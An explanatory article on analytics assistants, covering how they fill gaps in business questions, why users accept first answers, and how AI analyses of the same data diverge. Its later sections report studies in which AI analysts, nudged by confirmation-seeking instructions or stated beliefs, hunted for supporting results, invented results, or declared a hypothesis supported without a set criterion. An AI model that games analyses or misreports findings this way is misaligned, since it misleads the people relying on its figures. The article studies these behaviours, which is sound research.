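# Business analytics assistants that show their assumptions and alternative interpretations

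## How an analytics assistant turns a business question into one answer

An analytics assistant is software that answers plain-language questions about data by writing and running queries or analysis code. A sales manager types "Did revenue fall in the third quarter?" and gets back a number, a chart or a short explanation. Without the assistant, the manager would have to ask an analyst or find an existing dashboard with the right figure. Researchers have worked on the idea for decades. *Natural Language Interfaces to Data* (Quamar, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2022) traces it from keyword search to programs that write complicated database queries. By the time of that survey, commercial products such as Tableau and Power BI already included limited versions. Large language models now do much of this work, and some companies have built their own assistants with them. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house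 data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that works over a data platform of 70,000 datasets.

A typed question rarely specifies everything needed to calculate an answer. It may leave open what "revenue" covers, which table holds it and which earlier period to compare it with. When the assistant fills one of these gaps itself, it makes an assumption, which the user may never see. Designers have tried various interface features to show assumptions and alternative interpretations. The evidence is uneven on whether these features lead people to question an answer or test another one.

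### From the question to the answer

Quamar and colleagues split the job into three tasks: finding the things mentioned in the question, connecting them to the data and working out what the user wants, and generating the query. They regard the second task as the hardest and note that a question may have several valid interpretations of what the user wants computed. Current assistants follow much the same order. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Fabric data agent picks a data source, rephrases the question, writes a query in the language used by that source, and checks that the query is well formed. After the query runs, a language model usually turns the result into prose or a chart. The assistant has to fill gaps at each of these steps.

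An assistant has to interpret the question, which may be ambiguous or incomplete. In *LEXARA*, Palani and Setlur (2026) watched 16 professional analysts use a commercial assistant and found that 27 of their 80 requests were ambiguous. One analyst asked for "profit over time" from a dataset that had fields for net revenue and cost but none for profit, and the assistant plotted net revenue. Another asked for the top ten furniture products "by sales region with high profit", which could mean highly profitable products or highly profitable regions, and the assistant chose the second meaning. Other requests lack detail. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, gives the example "analyze sales trends", which doesn't specify the period, the comparison (last period, last year or a forecast) or the purpose. The OpenAI assistant asks a clarifying question when a request is unclear. If the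 user doesn't reply, it uses a default, so it may answer a question about business growth with no dates by looking at the last seven or 30 days.

The assistant next has to choose tables and metric definitions. Large companies keep many tables that look alike. An OpenAI employee quoted by Xu and colleagues complained of spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ; some include logged-out users and some don't. Metric definitions often exist only in analysts' heads. A semantic layer is a written record of them. It might define revenue as a particular column excluding cancelled orders, or "region" as where the customer lives rather than where the shop is. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, put 100 questions about a retail dataset to three leading models of the time. Given only the names and structure of the tables, the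 models got between 45.5% and 50.5% right. Adding a four-kilobyte document of definitions raised that to about 68%, which still left nearly a third of the answers wrong. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, so they have a stake in the result. Still, the pattern makes sense. The three models did about equally well within each condition, and even a more capable model has no way to determine a company's conventions without access to them.

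The assistant then writes and runs code, and errors at this step can go unnoticed. Suppose a table's returns column is empty for every order that nobody sent back. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a number minus an empty value gives an empty value, and the sum function skips empty values. A query that subtracts returns from sales order by order and then adds up the results will leave out every order without a return, and it will run without an error message. Rumiantsau and Fokeev call this kind of failure silent hallucination, in which the query returns a figure and a user who can't see the code trusts it. *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (2026) identified 153 cases of the wider problem across 236 analytical requests, in workflows that executed successfully but whose operations did not capture what the user meant. Some assistants do inspect their own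 results. OpenAI's, for instance, looks for a mistake if a query returns no rows, but a plausible wrong number would not trigger that check.

The assistant's written summary can make claims that the data don't support. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists unsupported causal claims among the typical failures, and its tests show that an answer can look right even when the analysis behind it is poor. The team put 50 business questions to an internal assistant at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, three times each with two model configurations. When asked to compare first-quarter revenue year over year, the stronger configuration typically came within about 0.3% of the reference figures. But it used the wrong source table and didn't break revenue down into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which would help explain the change. That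 configuration skipped the expected breakdown in 27 of 30 runs on finance questions.

The same configuration used different tables or interpreted the question differently between repeats on 41 of the 50 questions. Kolli and colleagues treat that count as a lower bound because they ran each question only three times. They studied one company's assistant, and the company's own staff wrote the reference answers, so the exact rates won't carry over to other products. But someone who asks another product a question once will probably also see one coherent answer and have no reason to suspect that a second attempt would have used other tables.

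### One question, three correct answers

The problems described so far can arise without any mistake. For example, suppose the manager of an invented retailer asks, "Did revenue fall in the third quarter?" Gross sales fell from 10.0 million in the second quarter to 9.6 million in the third, while the value of returned goods fell from 1.0 million to 0.4 million. Gross sales in the third quarter of the previous year were 9.0 million.

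| Reading of the question | Earlier period (millions) | Third quarter (millions) | Change | Did revenue fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross sales, against the second quarter | 10.0 | 9.6 | −4.0% | Yes |
| Net sales, against the second quarter | 9.0 | 9.2 | +2.2% | No |
| Gross sales, against the same quarter last year | 9.0 | 9.6 | +6.7% | No |

Each answer is correct under its own reading, and different people will prefer different readings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Statements of comprehensive income* (2020), a rule on what companies must report, defines net sales of goods as gross sales less discounts, returns and allowances, so an accountant will probably use the net figure. A sales director may care more about what the team sold before returns. Anyone in a seasonal business will want the comparison with last year. An assistant that tells the manager "Revenue fell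 4% in the third quarter" has calculated correctly, but two other sound readings give answers that contradict it.

### Three levels of alternatives

Each row of the table is an alternative interpretation of what the manager wants to know. Finding out which one applies is called disambiguation, and the manager is best placed to answer that.

Even after the manager has answered, the analyst must make analytic choices, which are decisions about how to compute or estimate the answer. If the manager wants net sales against the second quarter, the analyst must still decide whether a return counts against the quarter in which the goods came back or the quarter in which the shop sold them. Suppose that customers sent back another 0.3 million of third-quarter goods in October, and that every other return falls in the same quarter under either rule. Counting returns against the quarter of sale then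 lowers third-quarter net sales to 8.9 million and turns the 2.2% rise into a 1.1% fall. Both analyses are defensible, meaning that a competent analyst could justify either one. Asking the manager may not help much, because many managers will have no view on when to book a return.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that write SQL in dialogue with a user, similarly separates ambiguity of intent ("find elderly people", with no age given) from ambiguity of implementation, where the intent is clear but the query could handle rounding, ranking or empty values in several valid ways. The border isn't always sharp. The timing of returns, for example, arguably belongs to the meaning of "net sales". *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative research methods, provides a useful test, which is to state the target quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model before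 estimating it. If two analysts disagree about the target, they have different interpretations. If they agree on the target but get different numbers, the cause is their analytic choices or an error.

A candidate explanation is one hypothesis about why a pattern in the data occurred. In the example, net sales rose while gross sales fell because returns dropped from 1.0 to 0.4 million. Returns may have dropped because the products improved, the company tightened its returns policy, or the warehouse has not yet opened some returned parcels. The returns system may also have stopped recording some returns. Xu and colleagues show a similar case, in which an employee asked why use of a product feature had dipped in December, and the assistant traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun in mid-November.

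An assistant could be excellent at clarifying what a question means and still leave its users just as ready to believe the first explanation that fits the answer. A manager who picks "net sales, against the second quarter" from a menu gets a correct figure for a clear question, but knows no more than before about whether customers are happier or the warehouse is behind. Finding out takes other data, such as return rates by product before and after the policy changed, or a count of unopened parcels. Even the kind of breakdown that the Thumbtack assistant kept skipping would show only that returns had changed.

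Human analysts deal with the same spread of alternatives. For *Understanding the Role of Alternatives in Data Analysis Practices*, Liu, Boukhelifa and Eagan interviewed 12 people who analyse data at work but don't call themselves data scientists. These people have to explore different hypotheses as well as different data sources, methods and tools. *rTisane* (2023), a paper about a tool for statistical modelling, summarises their grouping as cognitive alternatives (hypotheses and mental models), artifact alternatives (the data, the model, the software) and execution alternatives (fine settings in the code). This grouping divides the alternatives somewhat differently, but it also separates a change of hypothesis from a change of method.

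### What designers have tried

The interface features under study fall into six families.

- A display of assumptions lists the assistant's choices next to the answer. OpenAI's assistant has one, and an analyst in Palani and Setlur's study asked for the same thing, with the chosen field names in bold.
- A choice among interpretations lets the user say which reading is right, before the answer or after it; Setlur and Tory (2022), in *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot?*, for example, tested a chatbot with a drop-down menu for refining its last response.
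- Side-by-side displays present several analyses of one question together, and at the far end of this family is multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible analyses and reports how the results vary.
- Critical prompts include provocations, short texts attached to an AI suggestion that criticise it or name an alternative.
- Interactive exploration allows the user to change an assumption and watch what happens to the result.
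- Designs that ask for the user's view first have people record what they expect before they see the data or the answer (belief elicitation), sometimes as a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes users think before they can proceed.

### What studies measure

All of these features aim at critical engagement, which means examining an answer and its alternatives before accepting it. Studies measure it in very different ways, and some of the measures are much better evidence than others. From weakest to strongest:

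1. Users say that they thought harder, usually in a questionnaire after the task.
2. Users notice an assumption. The manager can report, for instance, that the 4% fall refers to gross sales.
3. Users rely less on a misleading result when the researchers have planted one.
4. Users test an alternative themselves, by asking for net sales or by checking returns product by product.
5. Users decide better. The manager orders the right amount of stock for the winter.

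Self-reports are the least valuable measure because people's feelings about a system can differ from how they use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may put great trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, or distrust a system they have to use anyway. Self-reports and behavior can also agree. In the user study for *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025), a narrative-first analysis tool, participants rated the tool higher than the baseline for encouraging alternatives, and they also considered more alternatives with it (8.75 on average, against 3.25). The count is more convincing than the ratings, but it doesn't measure the quality of the alternatives.

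Testing an alternative ranks high on the list because people seldom do it without help. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) examined how people make sense of an AI agent's alternative analyses. Participants rarely suggested another method when asked what they would try next. One wanted to try "different analysis approaches" but couldn't think of any.

In the research that Raees and Papangelis review, overreliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. They trace overreliance and underreliance back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described the misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures. A study needs to measure both, because an interface that frightened users into rejecting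 every figure would eliminate overreliance but be useless. Underreliance also includes needless correction, as when the manager spends an afternoon rebuilding a net sales figure that was already correct.

Interventions don't reliably achieve this balance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, who may behave differently from a finance team.

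The usual definitions of overreliance require advice that is either correct or incorrect. But a manager who cancels an order because an assistant correctly reported that revenue fell 4% may have relied too much on that figure without accepting anything false. For analytics, overreliance therefore has to include giving one result more weight than it deserves. This is harder to score than accepting a wrong answer, because someone must first establish how much weight the result deserves.

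## Why people accept the first analysis they see

A manager who reads "Revenue fell 4% in the third quarter" could ask which revenue the assistant meant, or request a comparison with last year. People seldom do so unprompted. Psychologists and interface researchers have several explanations, and the best design depends on which is right. If the first number people see skews their later judgment, the interface should show an alternative beside it, or withhold it until they have thought about the question themselves. If checking takes too much effort, the designer should make it easier. Some users may be right not to check, and extra prompts would only waste their time.

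### Anchoring and how to weaken it

Anchoring means staying too close to the first value or answer seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974 how people start from an initial value and usually adjust too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies the idea to AI-assisted decisions, where the AI's answer becomes the starting point.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of estimates in pathology, measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway (a weight of advice of 0.51), so someone whose own estimate was 40 and who saw an AI estimate of 60 would typically end up near 50. Such a large influence isn't necessarily a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one. The anchoring grew stronger under time pressure.

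Psychologists disagree about why people's estimates stay so close to the anchor. One view is that adjusting takes time and effort. *Deciding Fast and Slow* cites a model by Lieder and colleagues in which stopping early is a rational trade of accuracy for time. If that is right, slowing the user down should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer proposed in 2000 that an anchor instead brings to mind knowledge that agrees with it. A manager who reads that revenue fell will remember the big customer who left and the competitor's summer sale, and probably won't think about returns. Given extra time, the manager might just think of more reasons for the fall. In Mussweiler and colleagues' first study, experts listed arguments against the value they had seen, and this reduced the anchor's effect.

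That remedy, known as considering the opposite, is older than the research on AI. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. In both experiments, this corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

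The usual warning under a chat window, that AI can make mistakes, is a lot like an instruction to be fair. It reminds users to be careful but doesn't show them what else might be true. A line reading "Net sales rose 2.2% over the same period" gives them an alternative to consider, much like the materials that Lord and colleagues used. Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" goes further by presenting evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of a recommendation. However, a sales figure from software is quite different from an opinion on a social issue, so Lord and colleagues' finding may not carry over.

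Cognitive forcing is a more general approach based on dual-process theory. It interrupts people so that they switch from fast, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking. *VArify* (2026), a paper about a tool for verifying AI answers in food science, lists the usual methods: delaying the answer, asking the user for a first judgment, or prompting them to think about risks and alternatives. It also notes that these methods encourage reflection without showing where the fault lies. For example, a ten-second delay gives the manager time to think about the 4% fall but doesn't direct them to check returns.

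How much this limitation matters probably depends on what the user already knows. The psychologist Daniel Willingham has argued that critical thinking depends on domain knowledge and isn't a skill that people can apply to any subject. A manager who walks past the warehouse every morning may need only a pause to think of the unopened parcels, but is unlikely to think of a different rule for booking returns, however long the pause.

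### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice, whereas anchoring and dual-process theory both treat it as a weakness of human thinking. They propose that people compare relying on the AI, which takes no effort, with doing the task themselves or checking the AI's work, and choose the option with the best balance of benefit and effort. If they are right, more people will check when checking takes less effort or when a right answer is worth more. Everyday behavior offers some support, since people rarely use a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

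The team tested the account on 731 online workers, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the error. The drawn path did not affect overreliance in small mazes, presumably because solving the maze was about as easy as checking the path, but it reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. When the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, overreliance dropped to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

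The other studies in the series also mostly fit the account. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance. Participants gave up more pay to get the path when the maze was harder, or when the path was drawn instead of written. Two predictions failed. The path didn't reduce overreliance in medium-sized mazes, and people who enjoy effortful thinking didn't respond to it differently in the large ones.

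For an analytics assistant, the SQL code behind an answer is like the written path, which is complete but hard for most managers to follow. A short label such as "gross sales, compared with the second quarter" is closer to the drawn line. The maze task differs from the manager's revenue question, though, because a maze has one correct exit and any path through a wall is wrong. The revenue question had three correct answers, so checking them would not have revealed an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results extend to high-stakes tasks or tasks without a single correct answer.

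Later evidence on stakes is mixed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, which was secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In one experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback. That is a big improvement, but participants with pay and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. Because they received both, the effect of money alone is unclear. Managers rarely get such immediate feedback, for example that they should have used net sales. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that raising the stakes did not significantly change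 the effect in its title.

To judge whether an answer is worth the effort of checking, people also need some idea of how likely it is to be wrong. In the same experiment by Shaw and Nave, participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. People may weigh effort against benefit as Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, and still check too little because they underestimate the chance of an error.

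### Cognitive load and the view through a keyhole

Showing people alternatives gives them more to read. Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, helps explain when that is a problem. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, summarises its three kinds of load:

- Intrinsic load comes with the task itself. Anyone comparing net sales across two quarters has to understand returns, whatever software they use.
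- Extraneous load comes from poor interface design, such as having to scroll back through a conversation to find an earlier chart.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, for instance working out why gross and net sales moved in opposite directions.

A second interpretation can add germane load, because the manager learns something about the business from the contrast between a 4% fall and a 2.2% rise. Twelve variants of the returns rule that all give roughly the same figure would mostly add reading. Showing alternatives could therefore help or overwhelm users, depending on how many there are, how much they differ and how easy they are to compare. This also means that if users report more mental effort with a new interface, the extra effort could be wasted or could be the thinking the designer hoped for.

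Reddy thinks chat is an extreme case of the "keyhole effect", a name that goes back to David Woods, who in 1984 described operators looking at a large information space through a small display. Suppose a user limited the analysis to Europe ten messages ago and excluded a product category before that. Both filters still apply, but neither is on the screen. The filters are part of the analytic state, along with the time window, the charts so far and the explanations under consideration. A user who forgets part of this state may draw the wrong conclusion from a correct chart.

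Reddy puts this into a formula for cognitive overload:

O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of items a person needs to reason correctly, v is the number of those that stay visible, and W is the number they can hold in working memory, which Reddy takes to be about four under load. O is the number left over. The manager might have to keep track of eight items: two filters, the definition of revenue, the comparison period, the rule for returns, one chart and two candidate explanations. In a pure chat, only the latest response is visible, so O is 8 − 1 − 4 = 3. If a sidebar keeps four of the items on screen, O falls to zero.

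The formula has no term for the effort of reading what is visible. An extra analysis adds one to m, but if it stays on the screen, it also adds one to v, so the overload doesn't change. The formula therefore wrongly implies that a display of fifty analyses is no harder to use than a display of five. Reddy recognises the problem elsewhere in the paper, warning that an interface that marks its confidence on every element could add to the load.

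The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations. Reddy lists four hypotheses that nobody had yet tested on modern chat systems. Compared with interfaces that keep the state visible, chat should:

- impose a higher cognitive load in multi-step analyses;
- lead to more conclusions drawn under forgotten filters;
- strengthen anchoring and confirmation bias, compared with seeing rival hypotheses side by side;
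- make people miss more differences between results.

Related evidence is mixed. Reddy cites a 2022 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which people needed more mental effort to do the same tasks with chatbots than with menus. But he also reports that users of StatZ, a conversational statistics tool, were faster and more accurate than with established point-and-click software, especially if they were novices. He attributes this to StatZ guiding users with expert knowledge, which leaves them less to keep track of. If so, hidden state is mainly a problem in open-ended exploration, and a well-guided chat could avoid much of it.

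### Challenging users or leaving them alone

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks more is at stake than catching bad answers or choosing better among good ones. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) describes a history professor who asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and got a "general consensus". The reply contained no obvious error, but a trained historian would want to know who constructed that account, from what sources, and how other accounts differ. Sarkar argues that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur" that criticises the user's work, asks about assumptions and offers counterarguments.

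*When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI in spreadsheets, treats false output as a problem that engineers know how to reduce. It argues that the lasting risk is a decline in people's critical thinking as they hand over more work, even when it is safe to do so. People tend to satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough, and output without obvious errors usually looks good enough. By this reasoning, the decline gets worse as assistants improve.

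The evidence for such a decline is weaker than the argument for it. Sarkar and colleagues cite studies showing that people who use AI produce more uniform work, and that people who dislike effortful reasoning rely more on technology. These studies suggest that people accept AI output too readily, not that they lose the ability to judge it. Shaw and Nave cite more direct evidence from endoscopy, a 2025 paper by Budzyń and colleagues, that repeatedly deferring to an AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it. It is unclear whether a sales manager would lose a comparable skill. Sarkar also concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users, and leaves open how many provocations to show and how often.

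The first argument for leaving users alone is that checking takes time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. Let κ be the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to fix it, and c the minutes someone loses later if it gets through. Checking saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above κ / (c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is κ times the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold. With these values, a person should spend about 11.5 minutes checking each draft from an assistant that is wrong 8.5% of the time, and no time if it is wrong 0.85% of the time.

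Once the assistant is accurate enough, a prompt that makes the user stop and think therefore only wastes time. But the model gives less support to a hands-off design than this suggests. Showing that an assistant is below the 0.85% threshold would take 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. Overestimating the assistant's accuracy also does more harm than underestimating it. If the assistant is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a user who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. A user who thinks it ten times less reliable than it is loses about seven minutes. Making checking easier also improves the finished work, because halving κ halves the threshold and fewer errors get through. On that point Lijo agrees with the cost-benefit account. The only experiment in the paper used AI reviewers, so how closely people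 follow the model is unknown.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds that the right amount of checking depends on whose effort and losses are counted. In its model, too, the gain from checking shrinks as the AI improves. Going from 65% to 95% accuracy cuts the gain from a given amount of checking to a seventh. But the worker does the checking, while the employer may bear more of the loss from a mistake, so a rational worker can check less than the employer needs. Leaving the manager alone may suit the manager but hurt the company, which ends up with too little winter stock.

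Both models also deal only with errors, not with questions that have several defensible answers. A more accurate assistant could get better at guessing which answer the manager needs, which would reduce the value of showing the others. But a low error rate alone isn't evidence that the assistant guesses better.

### Where the theories disagree

These accounts overlap a good deal. For example, almost all of them support making a relevant alternative easy to see. They differ on the following questions, which experiments can help to settle.

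| Question | One prediction | Opposing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter whether users think for themselves before or after they see the answer? | Yes. Once they have seen a number, it shapes what comes to mind (anchoring). | Not much, if checking takes the same effort either way (cost-benefit). |
| Does a pause help by itself? | Yes. Users need time to adjust or to start thinking deliberately (adjustment, cognitive forcing). | Not much. Users need a specific reason to doubt the answer (consider the opposite). |
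| Do higher stakes make people check? | Yes, because a right answer is worth more (cost-benefit). | Only a little. Trying harder to be fair doesn't bring the opposite to mind (consider the opposite). |
| Can an interface show too many alternatives? | Yes. Beyond some point, reading them crowds out thinking (cognitive load). | No, as long as they all stay visible (Reddy's formula, taken literally). |
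| Will users who reject more wrong answers also reject more right ones? | Yes, if the feature only makes accepting an answer harder (cognitive forcing). | No, if it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart (cheaper checking). |
| Do users need these features less as assistants get more accurate? | Yes. There are fewer errors to find (Lijo; Huang and colleagues). | No. They need them more, because they get less practice at judging (Sarkar and colleagues). |

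A single experiment will often bear on several rows. A side-by-side display, for instance, gives people a reason to doubt, makes comparison easier and gives them more to read, so a good result wouldn't show which of these mattered. The question about accuracy is harder still. A one-hour study can show whether people catch planted errors, but to find out whether their judgment declines, researchers would have to follow them through months of work with a good assistant and then test them without it.

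## How much AI analyses of the same data differ

Alternatives are worth showing only if sound analyses of the same data give noticeably different answers. The invented retailer's three answers to one revenue question show only that this is possible. The best evidence on whether it happens with real data comes from scientific datasets, which researchers have given first to teams of people and more recently to thousands of AI analysts.

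### Human analysts and the garden of forking paths

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football dataset and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias (one that chance alone would rarely produce), and nine did not. The odds ratios reported in their paper, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means equal odds for both groups. Among other decisions, the teams had to choose which other facts about a player to adjust for (the covariates), and they used 21 different combinations.

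A larger project suggests that the football question was not an exception. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. According to *Same Data, Different Results*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, most reanalyses still confirmed the main claim, but the size of the effect often differed. Results also differed among experienced analysts.

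The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the problem the "garden of forking paths" in 2013. An analyst repeatedly chooses among several reasonable options, often after looking at the data, and readers usually see only the options chosen. Letting the data influence these choices undermines the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. The usual calculation assumes that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led to a different test, the p-value is misleading, even if the analyst ran only one test and did not intend to cheat.

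Multiverse analysis runs every combination of the reasonable options for each decision in an analysis. Ten decisions with two options each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, analyses. Researchers often plot the results as a specification curve, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Few research teams used to do this because it took a great deal of human work.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

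In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with language models that wrote and ran their own code. They used the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and American election surveys. With the surveys, they tested whether people who watch more TV news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so the AI analysts were supposed to differ only in their analytic choices.

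Two Claude and two Qwen models analyzed the data under five personas, each set by a different version of the instructions. One persona was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was already convinced that it was true. The instructions for the other two, which were "confirmation-seeking", told the models to search exhaustively for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger version added, "I don't care how."

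An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs for faults such as inventing results, estimating the wrong quantity or omitting measures of uncertainty. The analyses that passed still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and in the election surveys they also differed on the direction of the effect.

In the election surveys, support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking persona than under the sceptical one. In the programming trial, it was 66 points higher. Auditing narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Most of the gap came from the instruction to search for support, since results under the sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly.

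Bertran and colleagues traced the spread to specific choices:

- In the election surveys, the AI analysts differed in the number of covariates, the regression method, the calculation of standard errors (which measure the uncertainty of an estimate) and whether to combine several election years.
- In the programming trial, they treated zeros in the data differently, adjusted for different covariates and made different allowances for variation within the data.
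- In the football data, they chose between linear and logistic regression, and handled clustered data and rare events in different ways.

As with the timing of returns, asking a sales manager to choose would not settle much.

Passing the audit is only weak evidence that an analysis was sound. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's, and it is hard to tell whether Claude did better work or the auditor preferred its own style. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked people with doctoral-level training in statistics to judge 40 AI analyses from a different experiment, without telling them that the analyses were produced by an AI. At least two of the three reviewers found no major error in 31 of the 40. The reviewers didn't agree very well, though, so which analyses count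 as "defensible" is partly a matter of opinion.

### Stating a belief or asking for support

Evidence conflicts on whether a user has to ask an analytics assistant for a biased search or can cause one merely by mentioning an opinion. Miao and colleagues told AI agents to use their best statistical judgment and added only a short paragraph stating a belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. Agents given opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them grew with each round and widened again when they chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

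The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents found essentially the same weak negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare, but interpreted it in different ways, either of which a competent analyst might choose. The agent with the anti-immigration persona treated it as evidence of an effect, while the one with the pro-immigration persona attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

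In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found almost no such effect with the same type of survey data. They ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each per condition. A stated anti-immigration belief changed some of the methods but barely changed the average estimates or the final verdicts. An instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis had a much larger effect, at least on Claude Code. Its estimates still hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. In 12 of those 20 runs, its plan set no rule for what would count as support, and it declared support in at least ten of the 12. With the same instruction, Codex declared support in only five runs, up from three.

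The two studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues looked at the one result that each agent picked out of 100, so a belief could influence the choice as well as the search. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run. They also compared one belief with a neutral prompt, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs. "I think revenue fell, can you check?" is probably much less risky than "Find me evidence that revenue fell." The Claude Code result also means an interface could show sound figures next to a sentence that misrepresents them.

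Cheap analysis makes selective reporting easier, because someone can keep asking until a welcome answer turns up and show colleagues only that one. An analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. To expose this kind of selection, they propose an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result t₀ is among acceptable analyses of the same data:

m(t₀) = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

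T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones. If only 3% of acceptable analyses show a fall at least as large as the reported one, m is 0.06. When the team calculated m-values for the human researchers' immigration results, 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the results were typical draws. A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, and it depends on the agents and prompts that produced the comparison set.

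### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether AI analysts could resolve their disagreements by reviewing each other's work. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about how the market had changed, using ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks American shares. The design copies a human study with 164 teams, which took an estimated 27 years' worth of work. The AI version took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

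The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. All of these estimates were statistically significant, and the choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance. This is a difference of interpretation, like gross and net sales, and the person asking could easily resolve it. The agents agreed more closely on other hypotheses. Estimates of the trend in the gap between quoted buying and selling prices centred on −6.2% a year, and the middle half of them spanned only 0.43 percentage points, so an interface that showed several of them would waste the user's time.

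Next, two AI reviewers commented on each report, and the agents revised their work. Forty-two percent of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Across the six hypotheses, agents moved away from the median slightly more often than towards it (36% versus 28%).

In the last stage, each agent read the five top-rated reports and revised again. This cut the spread by 80 to 99% within the groups of similar measures that converged, mainly because the agents copied what they had read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the swap. If an assistant lets several agents read each other's reports before it answers, their agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the answer is right.

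### How agents can build a multiverse

Gao and Xiao concluded that it is better to list the choices once than to run 150 agents that keep rediscovering the same ones. Their method, agentic multiverse analysis, tests the main result of a published paper:

1. An agent reproduces the published result from the original data.
2. Another agent reads the paper, data and code, and lists the possible choices. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
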